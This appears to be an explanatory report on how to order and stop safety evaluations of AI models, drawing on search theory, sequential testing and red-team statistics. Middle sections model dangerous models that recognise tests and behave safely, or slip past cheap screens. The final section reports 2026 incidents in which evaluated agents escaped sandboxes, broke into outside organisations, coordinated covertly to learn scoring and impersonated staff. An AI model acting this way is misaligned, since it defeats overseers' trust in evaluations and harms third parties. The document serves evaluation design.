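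The rule comes from the theory of searching for a hidden object. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, credits it to David Blackwell, whose solution another author reported in 1964, and to an independent paper by Black. Black (1965), in *Discrete Sequential Search*, proves it using only a graph of the probability of having found the object against the money spent. Each search adds a sloping segment, as wide as the search's cost and as high as its chance of success. The average cost of finding the object is the area above this line plus the small triangles under the segments. Every policy that is certain to eventually find the object uses the same segments, so the triangles always have the same total area. Only the area above the line depends on the order, and it is smallest when the steepest segments come first. The formula gives each segment's steepness. Repeating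 a test always gives a flatter segment than the run before, so the best order never puts a third run before the second.

Repeating a test helps only if each run is a fresh chance to catch a flaw. A test with d = 0.5 might catch any flaw half the time, or it might always catch half of all flaws and never catch the others. In the second case, one clean run shows that the test cannot catch any flaw that remains, and the team should look for a different test instead of repeating it. Hall (1976), in *Sequential Search with Random Overlook Probabilities*, finds conditions under which a rule of the same kind is still optimal when the chance of a miss is uncertain.

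*A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* (Ross, 1968) adds a reward for finding the object, here a flaw, and an option to stop searching. If the reward is the same in every category, the team should either run the test with the highest value in the formula or stop. It should never stop while the expected reward from one more test exceeds that test's cost. The result also covers a model that may have no flaw, since the team can represent that case as an imaginary category that no test can search.

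Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that there is no flaw, a 0.3 probability that there is one in the first category, and a 0.2 probability that there is one in the second. If finding the flaw is worth 20 times the cost of a test, the team should stop after four clean tests, when the chance that a flaw remains is 10 per cent. If it is worth 1,000 times the cost, they should stop after twelve, when the chance is about 0.16 per cent. Making the flaw fifty times more valuable to find only triples the number of tests, because each clean test makes a remaining flaw less likely.

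A searcher who looks only a few steps ahead can stop too soon. In one of Ross's examples, each test costs 50 and finding the object earns 100. The first box holds the object with probability 0.4 and has a perfect test, while the second holds it with probability 0.6 and has a test that detects it 65 per cent of the time. No single test is worth its cost, and neither is any plan of two tests. But if the first box is empty, the object must be in the second, where each further test costs 50 and earns 65 on average. A searcher who tests the first box and then, if it is empty, keeps testing the second until the object is found gains about 3.8 on average.

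The best test also changes if the team only has to name the flawed category by the end of a fixed budget. *Optimal Whereabouts Search* proves that the searcher should never search the box she would guess if the search failed. In the two-category example where a flaw is certain to exist, testing the second category once and guessing the first if the test finds nothing gives the right answer 96 per cent of the time. Testing the first and guessing the second if the test finds nothing is right 70 per cent of the time. The guessed category has the same role as the untested reserve under optional testing.

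### Wald's rule for a series of trials

If a test can also raise false alarms, one bad result no longer proves that something is wrong. Shahmoradi and Ünlüyurt (2018), in *Failure detection for series systems when tests are unreliable*, study this problem for a machine with one faulty part. They allow repeated tests, add the cost of wrong diagnoses to the cost of testing, and rely on approximate methods for large machines. The problem for a single category has an exact solution, the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published during the Second World War.

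Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compares two hypotheses, which here are that the model is dangerous and that it is acceptable. After each trial, the team multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of that result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. The team keeps testing while the odds lie between two bounds. It treats the model as dangerous if the odds reach the upper bound and as acceptable if they reach the lower bound.

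The earlier example of a danger that is either present or absent shows how costs set the bounds. Releasing a dangerous model without a safeguard loses 100, a safeguard costs 10, and the probability of danger is 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. The developer now has no perfect test but can run trials at 0.25 each. A dangerous model gives a harmful answer in two out of three trials, and an acceptable model in one out of three. Each harmful answer doubles the odds of danger, and each clean answer halves them.

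Working backwards gives the best bounds for stopping the tests. The developer should add the safeguard once harmful answers outnumber clean ones by five, at which point the probability of danger is 78 per cent. It should release the model without the safeguard once clean answers lead by three, at which point the probability of danger is 1.4 per cent.

| Plan | Average number of trials | Dangerous models missed | Acceptable models safeguarded | Average total cost |
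|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard at once | 0 | 0% | 100% | 10 |
| Nine trials, then follow the majority | 9 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 5.86 |
| Stop at a lead of five harmful or three clean | 8.7 | 12.2% | 2.7% | 4.52 |

If the number of trials is fixed in advance, nine is best. The sequential plan uses almost as many on average but makes fewer mistakes, because it stops early in clear cases and uses the trials it saves on close ones. When each trial costs less, the stopping bounds are further apart. At a cost of 0.1 per trial, the developer should wait for a lead of seven harmful answers or five clean ones before stopping.

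Wald's original version starts from tolerated error rates instead of costs. If α is the acceptable rate of false alarms and β the acceptable rate of misses, testing stops when the product of the likelihood ratios rises to about (1 − β)/α or falls to about β/(1 − α). With 5 per cent for both, the bounds are 19 and 1/19. In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer trials on average, whichever hypothesis is true. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) includes the costs of wrong actions and of sampling in the problem. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* explains that the rule based on costs is also a sequential probability ratio test.

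A real model's rate of harmful answers could be any value, not just one of two. *Bayesian sequential composite hypothesis testing in discrete time* (2021) treats this harder case. Testing still stops at one of two bounds, but the bounds can change as trials accumulate, and explicit solutions are rare.

A team cannot get the same savings by running an ordinary statistical test after every trial and stopping at the first significant result, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of cheaper ways to evaluate language models, also says that early stopping is reliable only with a rule designed for repeated looks at the data. It adds that comparing two closely matched models may still require almost the full set of questions.

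One rule already in use instead ends a series of trials once the estimated success rate is as precise as the user requires. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that applies this rule. In nine experiments of about 2,000 planned trials each, with a required range of 5 percentage points, the software would have cut the number of trials by between 57 and 97 per cent and changed the scores by only 0.6 percentage points on average.

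A release decision depends on whether the failure rate is above or below the limit, so precision alone is not quite the right target. If the limit is 1 per cent and the model fails 30 per cent of the time, a rough estimate is enough. When the rate is near zero, a range of 5 percentage points is much too wide. Pilditch's software therefore requires a range one-fifth as wide when measured performance is below 1 per cent, although none of the nine experiments had a rate low enough to trigger this. Even a range of 1 percentage point is too wide to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 200.

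### What a clean result can prove

Many safety tests end with no harmful answers at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from July, calculates how much such a result should reassure a developer. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial of a dangerous model produces harm and q₀ the chance for an acceptable model. After n clean, independent trials, the odds of danger change by the factor

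((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))ⁿ

Kaur takes 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public test set, and compares a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 with half that rate. If no prompt produces harm, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by 0.77, so a developer that started with even odds would still put the probability of the higher rate at 43 per cent. The two rates are hard to tell apart because they are close, but that is not the main reason the evidence is weak. The factor would still be 0.59 if the comparison were with a model that never causes harm.

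The number of prompts a developer needs rises in proportion as harm becomes rarer:

| Harm rate, compared with half that rate | Clean prompts that halve the odds | Clean prompts that cut the odds to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 921,028 |

The last column applies to a developer that starts with even odds that the model is unsafe and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay. This is the lower bound of Wald's test when trials are free. If a developer can run at most 100,000 trials, a clean result cannot halve the odds that the model is unsafe when the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is this rare, and the rates for biological and chemical misuse are largely unmeasured.

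Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, and describes the mathematics as elementary. It rests on the rule of three, from a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand about medical studies in which nothing went wrong. Under this rule, if n trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. For 520 prompts, that limit is 0.57 per cent, or 1 in 174. Kaur's affiliation matters more for the harm rates, which Kaur assumes, than for these figures, which anyone can check.

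Kaur emphasises that above a harm rate of about 1 in 750, 520 clean prompts are stronger evidence than a single failure. This claim needs some care, because at a rate of 1 in 100 the dangerous model would fail about five times in 520 prompts. A single failure would then also be evidence for the lower rate, so the claim compares two reassuring results.

Making a test better at distinguishing dangerous models from acceptable ones helps more than making it longer. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign, in which experts adapt their attacks as they go, that succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. One failed campaign cuts the odds of danger to a ninth, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts do at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign also succeeded against 85 per cent of acceptable models, five failed campaigns would reduce the odds by less than that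 one does. A developer therefore needs both success rates to judge a test. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure the success rate against dangerous models by running the campaign on a model known to be dangerous.

Only independent trials count in the formula, so an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. Variants of the same prompt aren't fully independent either. With 25 variants of each prompt and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts in total give about as much information as 153 independent ones.

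The test prompts may also differ from what users send. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real requests and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the requests. The requests came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the tests resemble real attacks.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, clean results are weaker evidence of safety, and running more trials does not fix this. Kaur cites research showing that language models can deliberately underperform on evaluations, and argues that a single such strategy limits what all the trials together can reveal.

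Let t be the probability that a dangerous model recognises a given kind of test and then behaves safely throughout. Otherwise each trial exposes it with probability d. If an acceptable model never fails, n clean trials change the odds of danger by the factor

t + (1 − t)(1 − d)ⁿ

With d = 0.01 and no recognition (t = 0), 520 clean prompts cut the odds of a hidden flaw to about half a per cent of their starting value. With t = 0.2, the same prompts cut them only to 20.4 per cent, and even a million prompts could not bring them below 20 per cent. This test can therefore miss some flaws however often the team repeats it.

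A second kind of test helps if it is hard to recognise for different reasons. If t is again 0.2 for each kind and the chances of recognising them are independent, enough clean trials of both could lower the odds to 4 per cent of their starting value. If a model that recognises one kind always recognises the other, the limit stays at 20 per cent. In either case, a failure keeps most of its value as evidence, because a model that aims to pass has no reason to pretend to be dangerous.

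Recognition also distorts estimates of how often a test catches dangerous models. A developer may find that a campaign exposes 90 per cent of its deliberately dangerous reference models. If those models do not notice the test but the new model does, the chance of exposing the new model, if it is dangerous, is below 90 per cent, and a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies.

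### An expensive trial without a clear answer

Trials with people avoid some of these problems because they measure what users achieve with a model's help, but they can still be inconclusive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work that could be misused.

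Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The participants' attendance alone came to about 22,600 hours.

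On the main outcome, four of the 77 participants with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut the success rate by about three quarters, had no effect or more than doubled it.

The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If the true rates were 6.6 and 13.2 per cent, a conventional test would need more than 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

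The result still changes the odds between specific hypotheses. Based only on how the nine successes divide between the groups, the odds that the models double a novice's odds of success, rather than having no effect, fall to about 0.4 times their previous value. The odds of a tripling, rather than no effect, fall to about 0.17 times their previous value. The test was therefore more useful to a developer worried about a very large effect than to one worried about a doubling, who learned little for the money spent.

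Other measures from the same participants were more informative. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the results were in. They estimated an improvement on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The main result has the same upper end by coincidence.) Measuring partial progress gives more evidence per participant, but the evidence is about a less serious danger, because someone who gets further and then fails has not made a virus.

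The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and they apply to models from mid-2025. A developer that had waited for them before a release would have learned about older models and would still have had to decide whether to add a safeguard as a precaution.

### Screening before the full test

An expensive test is easier to justify if a cheap one first shows that it is worth running. *The Pandora's Box Problem with Sequential Inspections* (Aouad, Ji and Shaposhnik, 2025) adds this option to Weitzman's model. The searcher can pay a small fee to partially open a box and get a hint about its prize, or pay the full fee to see the prize at once. She can take a prize only from a box she has fully opened.

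Suppose a screen for biological misuse (category C in the running example) costs 0.05 and reveals only whether the harm averted is zero. Two times in three it is zero, and the team can skip the full test. The average cost of examining C falls from 0.25 to 0.133, and C's reservation value rises from 5 to 7.33. Under mandatory testing, the screen raises the harm averted by the best policy, after fees, from 2.711 to 2.828. This gain is larger than the gain from allowing the team to leave categories untested. The screen is worth using if it costs less than 0.167, which is the full test's fee multiplied by the chance of avoiding it.

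The index rule for tests in fixed stages is no longer optimal when the searcher may skip the screen, and Aouad and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is then NP-hard. In their numerical experiments, threshold rules like Weitzman's still gave the best action in more than 92 per cent of situations. A simpler policy, in which the searcher chooses in advance which boxes to screen, also came very close to the optimum. Screening was most useful when there were many boxes with similar prospects, because when the boxes differed a lot, the searcher already knew much of the order.

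A screen that clears dangerous models can leave the team worse off than having no screen. If the screen for C wrongly gave a result of zero in one out of five cases where the true value is 10, the gain from using it would fall from 0.117 to 0.045. If it did so in two out of five, the team would do better without it. A model that could detect a cheap automated screen but not a study with experts would pass the screen and never be given the study. The developer can check for wrongly cleared models by occasionally running the full test on a model that has passed the screen.

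## Related categories and unknown probabilities

The rules for ordering tests assume that a result in one category gives no information about another, and that the team knows how likely each result is before testing. A release team can rarely be sure of either assumption.

### One ability behind several dangers

Suppose a model's general capability is high with probability 0.3 and otherwise low. Each category is dangerous with probability 0.6 if capability is high and 0.05 if it is low. Given the capability level, the categories are independent. Before any test, the probability that biology is dangerous is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.215.

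A dangerous cyber result raises the probability of high capability to 0.18/0.215, or 0.84, and the probability of biological danger to 0.51. A clean cyber result lowers them to 0.15 and 0.134.

The cyber test can therefore be worth running for its effect on the biology decision alone. Suppose a biological safeguard costs 20 and prevents a loss of 100, and there is no time for a biology trial. At a probability of 0.215, the developer should add the safeguard, because leaving it out would cost 21.5 on average. After a clean cyber result, leaving it out costs only 13.4 on average, so the developer should omit it. The cyber test saves an average of 0.785 × (20 − 13.4), or about 5.2. A perfect biology trial would save 15.7, so the cyber test provides a third of that benefit even though it includes no questions about pathogens. If the categories were independent, the cyber test would save nothing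 in biology.

Such news also affects the order of tests. Suppose that testing is mandatory, the team can finish one safeguard programme, and a programme averts harm only if its category is dangerous:

| Risk category | Harm averted if dangerous | Test cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 5 | 0.25 |
| Manipulation | 5 | 0.25 |
| Biological misuse | 10 | 1.25 |

If the categories were independent, each with a 0.215 chance of danger, Weitzman's rule would put biology first, with a reservation value of 4.19 against 3.84 for the other two. If the categories share a capability, however, the team should start with a cheap test, such as cyber. If cyber is dangerous, the team should test biology next, because it has a 51 per cent chance of gaining another 5 for a fee of 1.25. If cyber is not dangerous, the team should test manipulation next, and then test biology only if manipulation is dangerous.

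| Policy | Average harm averted, net of test costs |
|---|---|
| Cyber first, next test chosen by the result | 1.528 |
| Best fixed order: cyber, manipulation, biology | 1.474 |
| Weitzman's order for independent categories: biology, cyber, manipulation | 1.362 |

The best fixed order loses 0.054 because, after a dangerous cyber result, the team must pay for a manipulation test it cannot use before it reaches biology. Weitzman's order loses three times as much because the team pays for the expensive trial before learning from the cheap tests whether the trial is worth its price.

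Dependence can also make a clean result in one category a reason to test the others. If at most one category can be dangerous, each clean result makes the remaining categories more likely to be dangerous, so the team has reason to continue where it would otherwise stop.

If any single flaw blocks the release, the team can keep a fixed test order even when categories are related, because it continues testing only after a pass.

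### What is known about correlated search

A team with a short list can still work backwards, but it has to keep track of every result so far, not just the best one.

For longer lists, an index rule can still be optimal if the options depend on one another in certain ways. *Nested Search* (Zhang, 2026), a preliminary paper, arranges the options as the tips of a tree, with the factors they share on the branches. The searcher must pay to learn each shared factor before she can examine anything beyond it, and she must complete every stage leading to an option before she can choose it. The best policy then uses an index for each branch, recalculated from what she has learned on the way to it. *Markovian Pandora's box* (2025) also reports an explicit solution when the dependence forms a set of such trees.

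In the example, the shared factor is general capability. If a test could reveal it exactly, the categories would then be independent and Weitzman's rule would apply. The team would test biology first if capability was high and could stop at once if it was low. This plan yields 1.887 before subtracting the cost of the capability test, so that test is worth running if it costs less than about 0.36. Zhang's theorem requires the searcher to inspect the shared factor first, but the team in the example may skip the capability test.

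Without such a structure, Scully and Terenin expect an index to give a strong policy but not an optimal one. Tests must now serve both to find a good option and to learn about the untested ones, and these aims can conflict. Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues show in *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2021) that finding a nearly optimal policy is about as hard as the uniform decision tree problem, where the goal is to identify the correct one of several equally likely hypotheses with as few tests as possible. Nobody knows whether a fast method can always get within a fixed multiple of the optimum for that problem.

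Researchers have therefore mostly compared their methods with a weaker benchmark, the best policy that fixes its order in advance but may stop at any time. In the example, that is the policy worth 1.474. Gergatsouli and Tzamos (2023), in *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations*, recalculate the reservation values after each result. If the searcher updates her probabilities only on the fact that she has not yet stopped, her average cost is at most 4.43 times that of the benchmark. If she updates on the exact result, the proven bound loosens to 5.83 times, though this does not mean that using more information gives worse results.

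*Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem* (Bansal, Huang and Zhu, 2025) reduced the factor to 4. Its example is a company that runs small trials to decide how to train its next language model and wants to finish as early as possible. The method uses the solution to an optimization problem to draw a random search order, then stops when the cost of searching further is too high compared with the best option found. No fast method can guarantee a factor below 4 unless P = NP.

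The factor applies to a *cost*, the testing fees plus the price of the option chosen. If the best fixed-order policy costs 10 on average, the method costs at most 40. A developer could use it to look for the cheapest supplier of a safeguard when suppliers' prices tend to move together. The developer still would not know how its cost compared with that of a policy that changes the testing order in response to results.

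The guarantee does not apply to harm averted minus test costs, because a small error in either can wipe out the difference. Suppose the best policy averts 10 and spends 9 on tests, for a net gain of 1. A method that averted 5 per cent less and spent 5 per cent more would gain only 0.05. Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues (2019) prove in *Pandora's Box with Correlations* that no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best net gain when correlations are arbitrary, even compared with a policy that opens a fixed set of boxes. This is a worst case over all possible correlations, and a team with three categories and one shared cause is far from it.

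### How much a wrong prior costs

In the original running example, category C (biological misuse) goes first under mandatory testing because of its one in twenty chance of averting 10. Write p for that chance, and suppose that any probability taken from the top result moves to 0. C's reservation value is then 10 − 0.25/p, which equals A's value of 4 when

p = 0.25/6 ≈ 0.042

C therefore loses first place when its chance of the top result falls from 5 per cent to about 4.2 per cent. Hardly any expert could justify choosing one of these figures over the other.

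Choosing the wrong order costs little. While p is above 3.3 per cent, C still comes before B, and the advantage of starting with C instead of A is 1.5p − 0.0625. This is 0.0125 at 5 per cent, zero at 4.2 per cent and −0.0125 at 3.3 per cent, so the wrong order costs at most a twentieth of one test fee in that range. Even if the top result were impossible, a team that started with C would lose about 0.22, slightly less than the fee.

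When the possible danger is more severe, the best order is less sensitive to p, but choosing the wrong order loses more. If C's top result were 100, C would stay first as long as p was above about 0.26 per cent. A team that estimated p below that level, and so started with A, would lose at least 1.1 on average if p were really 5 per cent, which is more than four test fees.

### Learning the probabilities from earlier releases

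A developer that releases models repeatedly might estimate the probabilities from its own test records. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Monotone Stochastic Optimization under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Hu and Ghuge, 2026) analyses a searcher who starts without the probabilities, faces the same problem in many rounds and sees only the results of the options she examines. She gives optimistic estimates to options she has seldom examined, which favours them. With n options and T rounds, her total shortfall compared with someone who knows the probabilities grows roughly as √(nT), so her average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as √(n/T).

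That is slow for a company that releases a few models a year. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, cutting the average shortfall to a tenth of the full range of outcomes takes 100 rounds per category, or 1,000 releases for ten categories. Rare results are particularly hard to learn about. If C's top result has a 5 per cent chance, a developer has a 36 per cent chance of never seeing it in 20 releases. The developer would need about 2,600 comparable releases to estimate the 5 per cent chance to within 0.8 percentage points, enough to tell it from 4.2 per cent.

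Successive releases are not comparable. Hu and Ghuge assume that the probabilities stay fixed and that the options are independent. A new generation of models can violate both assumptions, because greater general ability can raise the danger in every category. In Anthropic's weapons-planning trial, Claude Opus 4 raised scores much more than Claude Sonnet 3.7 had, so the earlier model's record would have made the later one look safer than it was.

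Correlations are even harder to learn. Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues (2019) describe a case where the contents of the first few boxes encode the location of the best one. A searcher who knew the code could read it and go straight to the best box, but she could not learn the code from past cases unless the same combinations kept recurring.

A developer can do better if it can measure something that predicts the change. Beyhaghi and Cai describe a version of the problem in which the probabilities differ from round to round, but the searcher sees some features of each round beforehand and can estimate the reservation values from them. A developer might try using a model's general test scores as one of these features. That works only while general scores relate to specific dangers as they did before, and a new training method could change that relation.

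### Minimax regret

A team can also choose a policy without probabilities. A policy's *regret* in a given situation is how much worse it does than a searcher who already knows every result. *Minimax regret* selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

*Pandora's Box Reopened* applies this criterion to boxes that are either empty or contain a prize, where all prizes have the same known size. The searcher knows the fee for opening each box but knows nothing about where the prizes are, and she allows for any correlation between their locations. She may take only a prize she has found.

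Suppose a single category has a test that costs 4 and a safeguard that averts a loss of 10 if the danger exists. If the danger exists, a team that never tests does 6 worse than an informed team, which would spend 4 to avert the loss of 10. If it doesn't, a team that always tests wastes 4. A team that tests with probability 0.6 has an average shortfall of 2.4 in both cases: 0.6 × 4 without the danger and 0.4 × 6 with it. No other policy has a smaller worst-case average shortfall. In general, if the safeguard averts a loss of u and the test costs c, testing with probability (u − c)/u minimizes the worst-case average shortfall.

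With several categories, the team can also test the wrong one. In the worst case, at most one category contains a danger. Additional dangers would only help the team, while the informed searcher needs only the one with the lowest fee. If all the fees are equal, the best policy decides at random, once, whether to start testing. If the team starts, it tests the categories in random order until it finds the danger or has tested them all. The order must be random because, with a fixed order, the worst case is that the danger is in the last category.

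| Number of categories | Chance that the team starts testing | Worst average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 43% | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0% | 6.0 |

With five categories, the team would need three tests on average to find a danger that it knew was there. Those tests would cost 12 for a gain of 10, so the team does not test at all. This result is uncomfortable for a safety team, because a longer list of possible dangers leads to less testing, but it depends on tests being expensive. With the running example's fee of 0.25 and a prize of 10, a team with three categories would start testing 95 per cent of the time, and a team would refuse outright only if it had more than 79 categories.

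When fees differ, the team tests cheaper categories first. It groups categories with similar fees and randomizes the order within each group. It may stop at random between groups, but once it starts a group, it tests every category in that group unless it finds the danger.

The team also has to keep to its plan. Suppose it has three categories with fees of 4, draws lots, starts, and gets one clean result. The plan requires it to continue, but if it reapplied the criterion to the remaining two categories, it would continue only half the time. A developer using this rule would have to draw the lots before the first test and commit to the outcome.

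The worst shortfall falls from 5.1 to 4.7 if the team knows that the three categories are independent and equally likely to be dangerous, even if it doesn't know how likely. With this knowledge, the team can also make a new decision after each result and still follow the best policy.

### Rough probabilities or none

A Bayesian, who would put a probability on every unknown, can object that the robust rule contains a probability too. The rule is the best response to one particular belief, which with a single category puts the chance of danger at c/u. That chance falls from 40 to 20 per cent when the cost of the test falls from 4 to 2, although a cheaper test does not make a model safer. The rule also ignores evidence, such as the clean cyber result that lowered the chance of biological danger from 0.215 to 0.134. A rule based on rough probabilities would use that evidence, and outsiders could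 see and dispute the probabilities.

People also have good reason to distrust such numbers, because the developer both pays for the tests and sets the prior. It could put C's probability at 4 per cent instead of 5 to move an inconvenient test down the list, and no outsider could prove it wrong. Fees are easier to audit. But the robust rule still requires an estimate of the harm at stake, and for a biological attack that estimate is as disputed as the probability.

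For ordering a few tests with moderate stakes, the Bayesian has the better case, because mistakes in the order lose so little. For rare and severe dangers, the team can state a range instead of a single number and compare the possible orders across it. Suppose it thinks C's chance of the top result, still worth 10, is between 3.3 and 10 per cent. Compared with a team that knows the true chance but not the test results, it would lose at most 0.0125 by starting with C and at most 0.0875 by starting with A. It should therefore start with C, and it need not decide whether the chance is 4 per cent or 5.

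## Tests that can themselves cause harm

In the models of testing described so far, a test uses money, staff and time but hurts nobody. But in 2026, tests of AI models' hacking ability led to break-ins at organisations that had no part in the tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their testing as a result.

### Break-ins during cyber evaluations

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It had switched off some of its products' safeguards to measure the most the models could do, and it meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They obtained limited private data from Hugging Face. They also entered four accounts on four other services,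 OpenAI (2026) reported in an update to its first announcement.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the models' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counted roughly 1,200 agents, or separately running copies of the models, that had found an unauthorised way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The investigators did not examine the later damage to OpenAI's own systems.

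OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs. In six of them, models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection open. Four of the runs hit the same company and reached a database of its users. In another run, harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the break-in.

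Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. In July it had mainly blamed the test set-up, but its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models had also been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

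Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. By 31 August they were running again under stricter rules, though some high-risk training remained paused, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs involved on 19 July and later paused some training. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold and other work was slowly resuming.

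OpenAI's 11-day halt after the September incident ended on 1 October. By late that month, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as intended, can cause such incidents as well as cyber tests. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October in which agents in another company's alignment evaluation probed the research group's site and impersonated staff, but reached no private data. METR (2026) had found no evidence by the end of August that agents had hacked outsiders during its own evaluations, but it had completed only an initial scan.

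### From a rate per run to a chance per test

Six harmful runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A single test can involve hundreds or thousands of runs, so its chance of an accident, q, is much higher than that of one run. If runs were independent and each had this rate of harm, the chance of an accident would be 2 per cent over 475 runs and 10 per cent over 2,500. If the four runs that hit the same company count as one incident, it would take about twice as many runs to reach each percentage.

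These rates are a poor guide to other tests. All of Anthropic's incidents occurred in evaluations that one partner built, which had a fault that better checks could have caught. OpenAI's agents helped one another, so their runs were far from independent. The 2 and 10 per cent figures used below are illustrative.

### Accidents in the reservation value

The factor β in Weitzman's full model can represent accidents instead of delay if 1 − β equals q, the probability of an accident. In this version, an accident ends the search and the searcher loses all its rewards, including the fallback.

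Take a category that averts R with probability p and otherwise nothing. A team with a fallback of z that tests this category and then stops gets, on average,

−c + (1 − q)(pR + (1 − p)z)

The reservation value is the z at which this equals z itself:

z = ((1 − q)pR − c) / (1 − (1 − q)(1 − p))

The numerator is the average net gain from one test when the fallback is 0. The denominator is the chance that the test ends the search, by success or by accident. With R = 10, p = 0.3 and c = 1, the reservation value is 6.67 without accidents, 6.18 at q = 0.02 and 4.59 at q = 0.1.

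These figures leave out the harm to outsiders. If an accident does them harm worth H, the team should add qH to the test cost. With H = 20 and q = 0.02, the test cost rises from 1 to 1.4 and the reservation value falls to 4.90. A developer that ignored outsiders would still use 6.18, so it would test this category before any other with a reservation value between 4.90 and 6.18.

Weitzman's accident is harsher than the real ones, after which the developers resumed testing. If an accident only ruins the test that caused it, the reservation value is R − c/((1 − q)p), with any outside harm again added to c:

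| Effect of an accident | Reservation value at q = 0.02 | Reservation value at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruins this test only | 6.60 | 6.30 |
| Ends the search and wipes out its rewards | 6.18 | 4.59 |
| Ruins this test and costs outsiders 20 | 5.24 | below 0 |
| Ends the search, wipes out its rewards and costs outsiders 20 | 4.90 | below 0 |

A reservation value below 0 means the test is not worth running even if the team has no fallback. At q = 0.02, the harm to outsiders lowers the reservation value more than ending the search does. A temporary pause falls between the first two cases, and the team can add its average cost to c in the same way.

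### A hazardous test in the running example

Suppose the test for cyber misuse (A) has a 2 per cent chance of an accident that ends the search, wipes out its rewards and does harm of 20 to outsiders, while the tests for manipulation (B) and biological misuse (C) are safe. Including the expected harm to outsiders raises the cost of testing A from 0.25 to 0.65, and A's reservation value falls from 4 to 2.17, below B's 2.5. Under mandatory testing, the team still starts with C but now tests B before A. It stops if B's result is 3, so the chance that it tests A falls from 95 to 47.5 per cent.

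When testing is optional, the team never tests A. Testing A helps most when the fallback is 2.5, and even then it adds only 0.56 on average, less than its cost of 0.65. The best policy is to test C and, unless the result is 10, choose A without testing it.

| Cyber test | Best policy under mandatory testing | Best policy under optional testing | Gain from optional testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2.711 | 2.753 | 0.042 |
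| Hazardous | 2.319 | 2.625 | 0.306 |

The hazard makes being able to skip a test about seven times as valuable. Requiring every category to be tested before it can be safeguarded therefore sacrifices much more value when one of the tests is dangerous.

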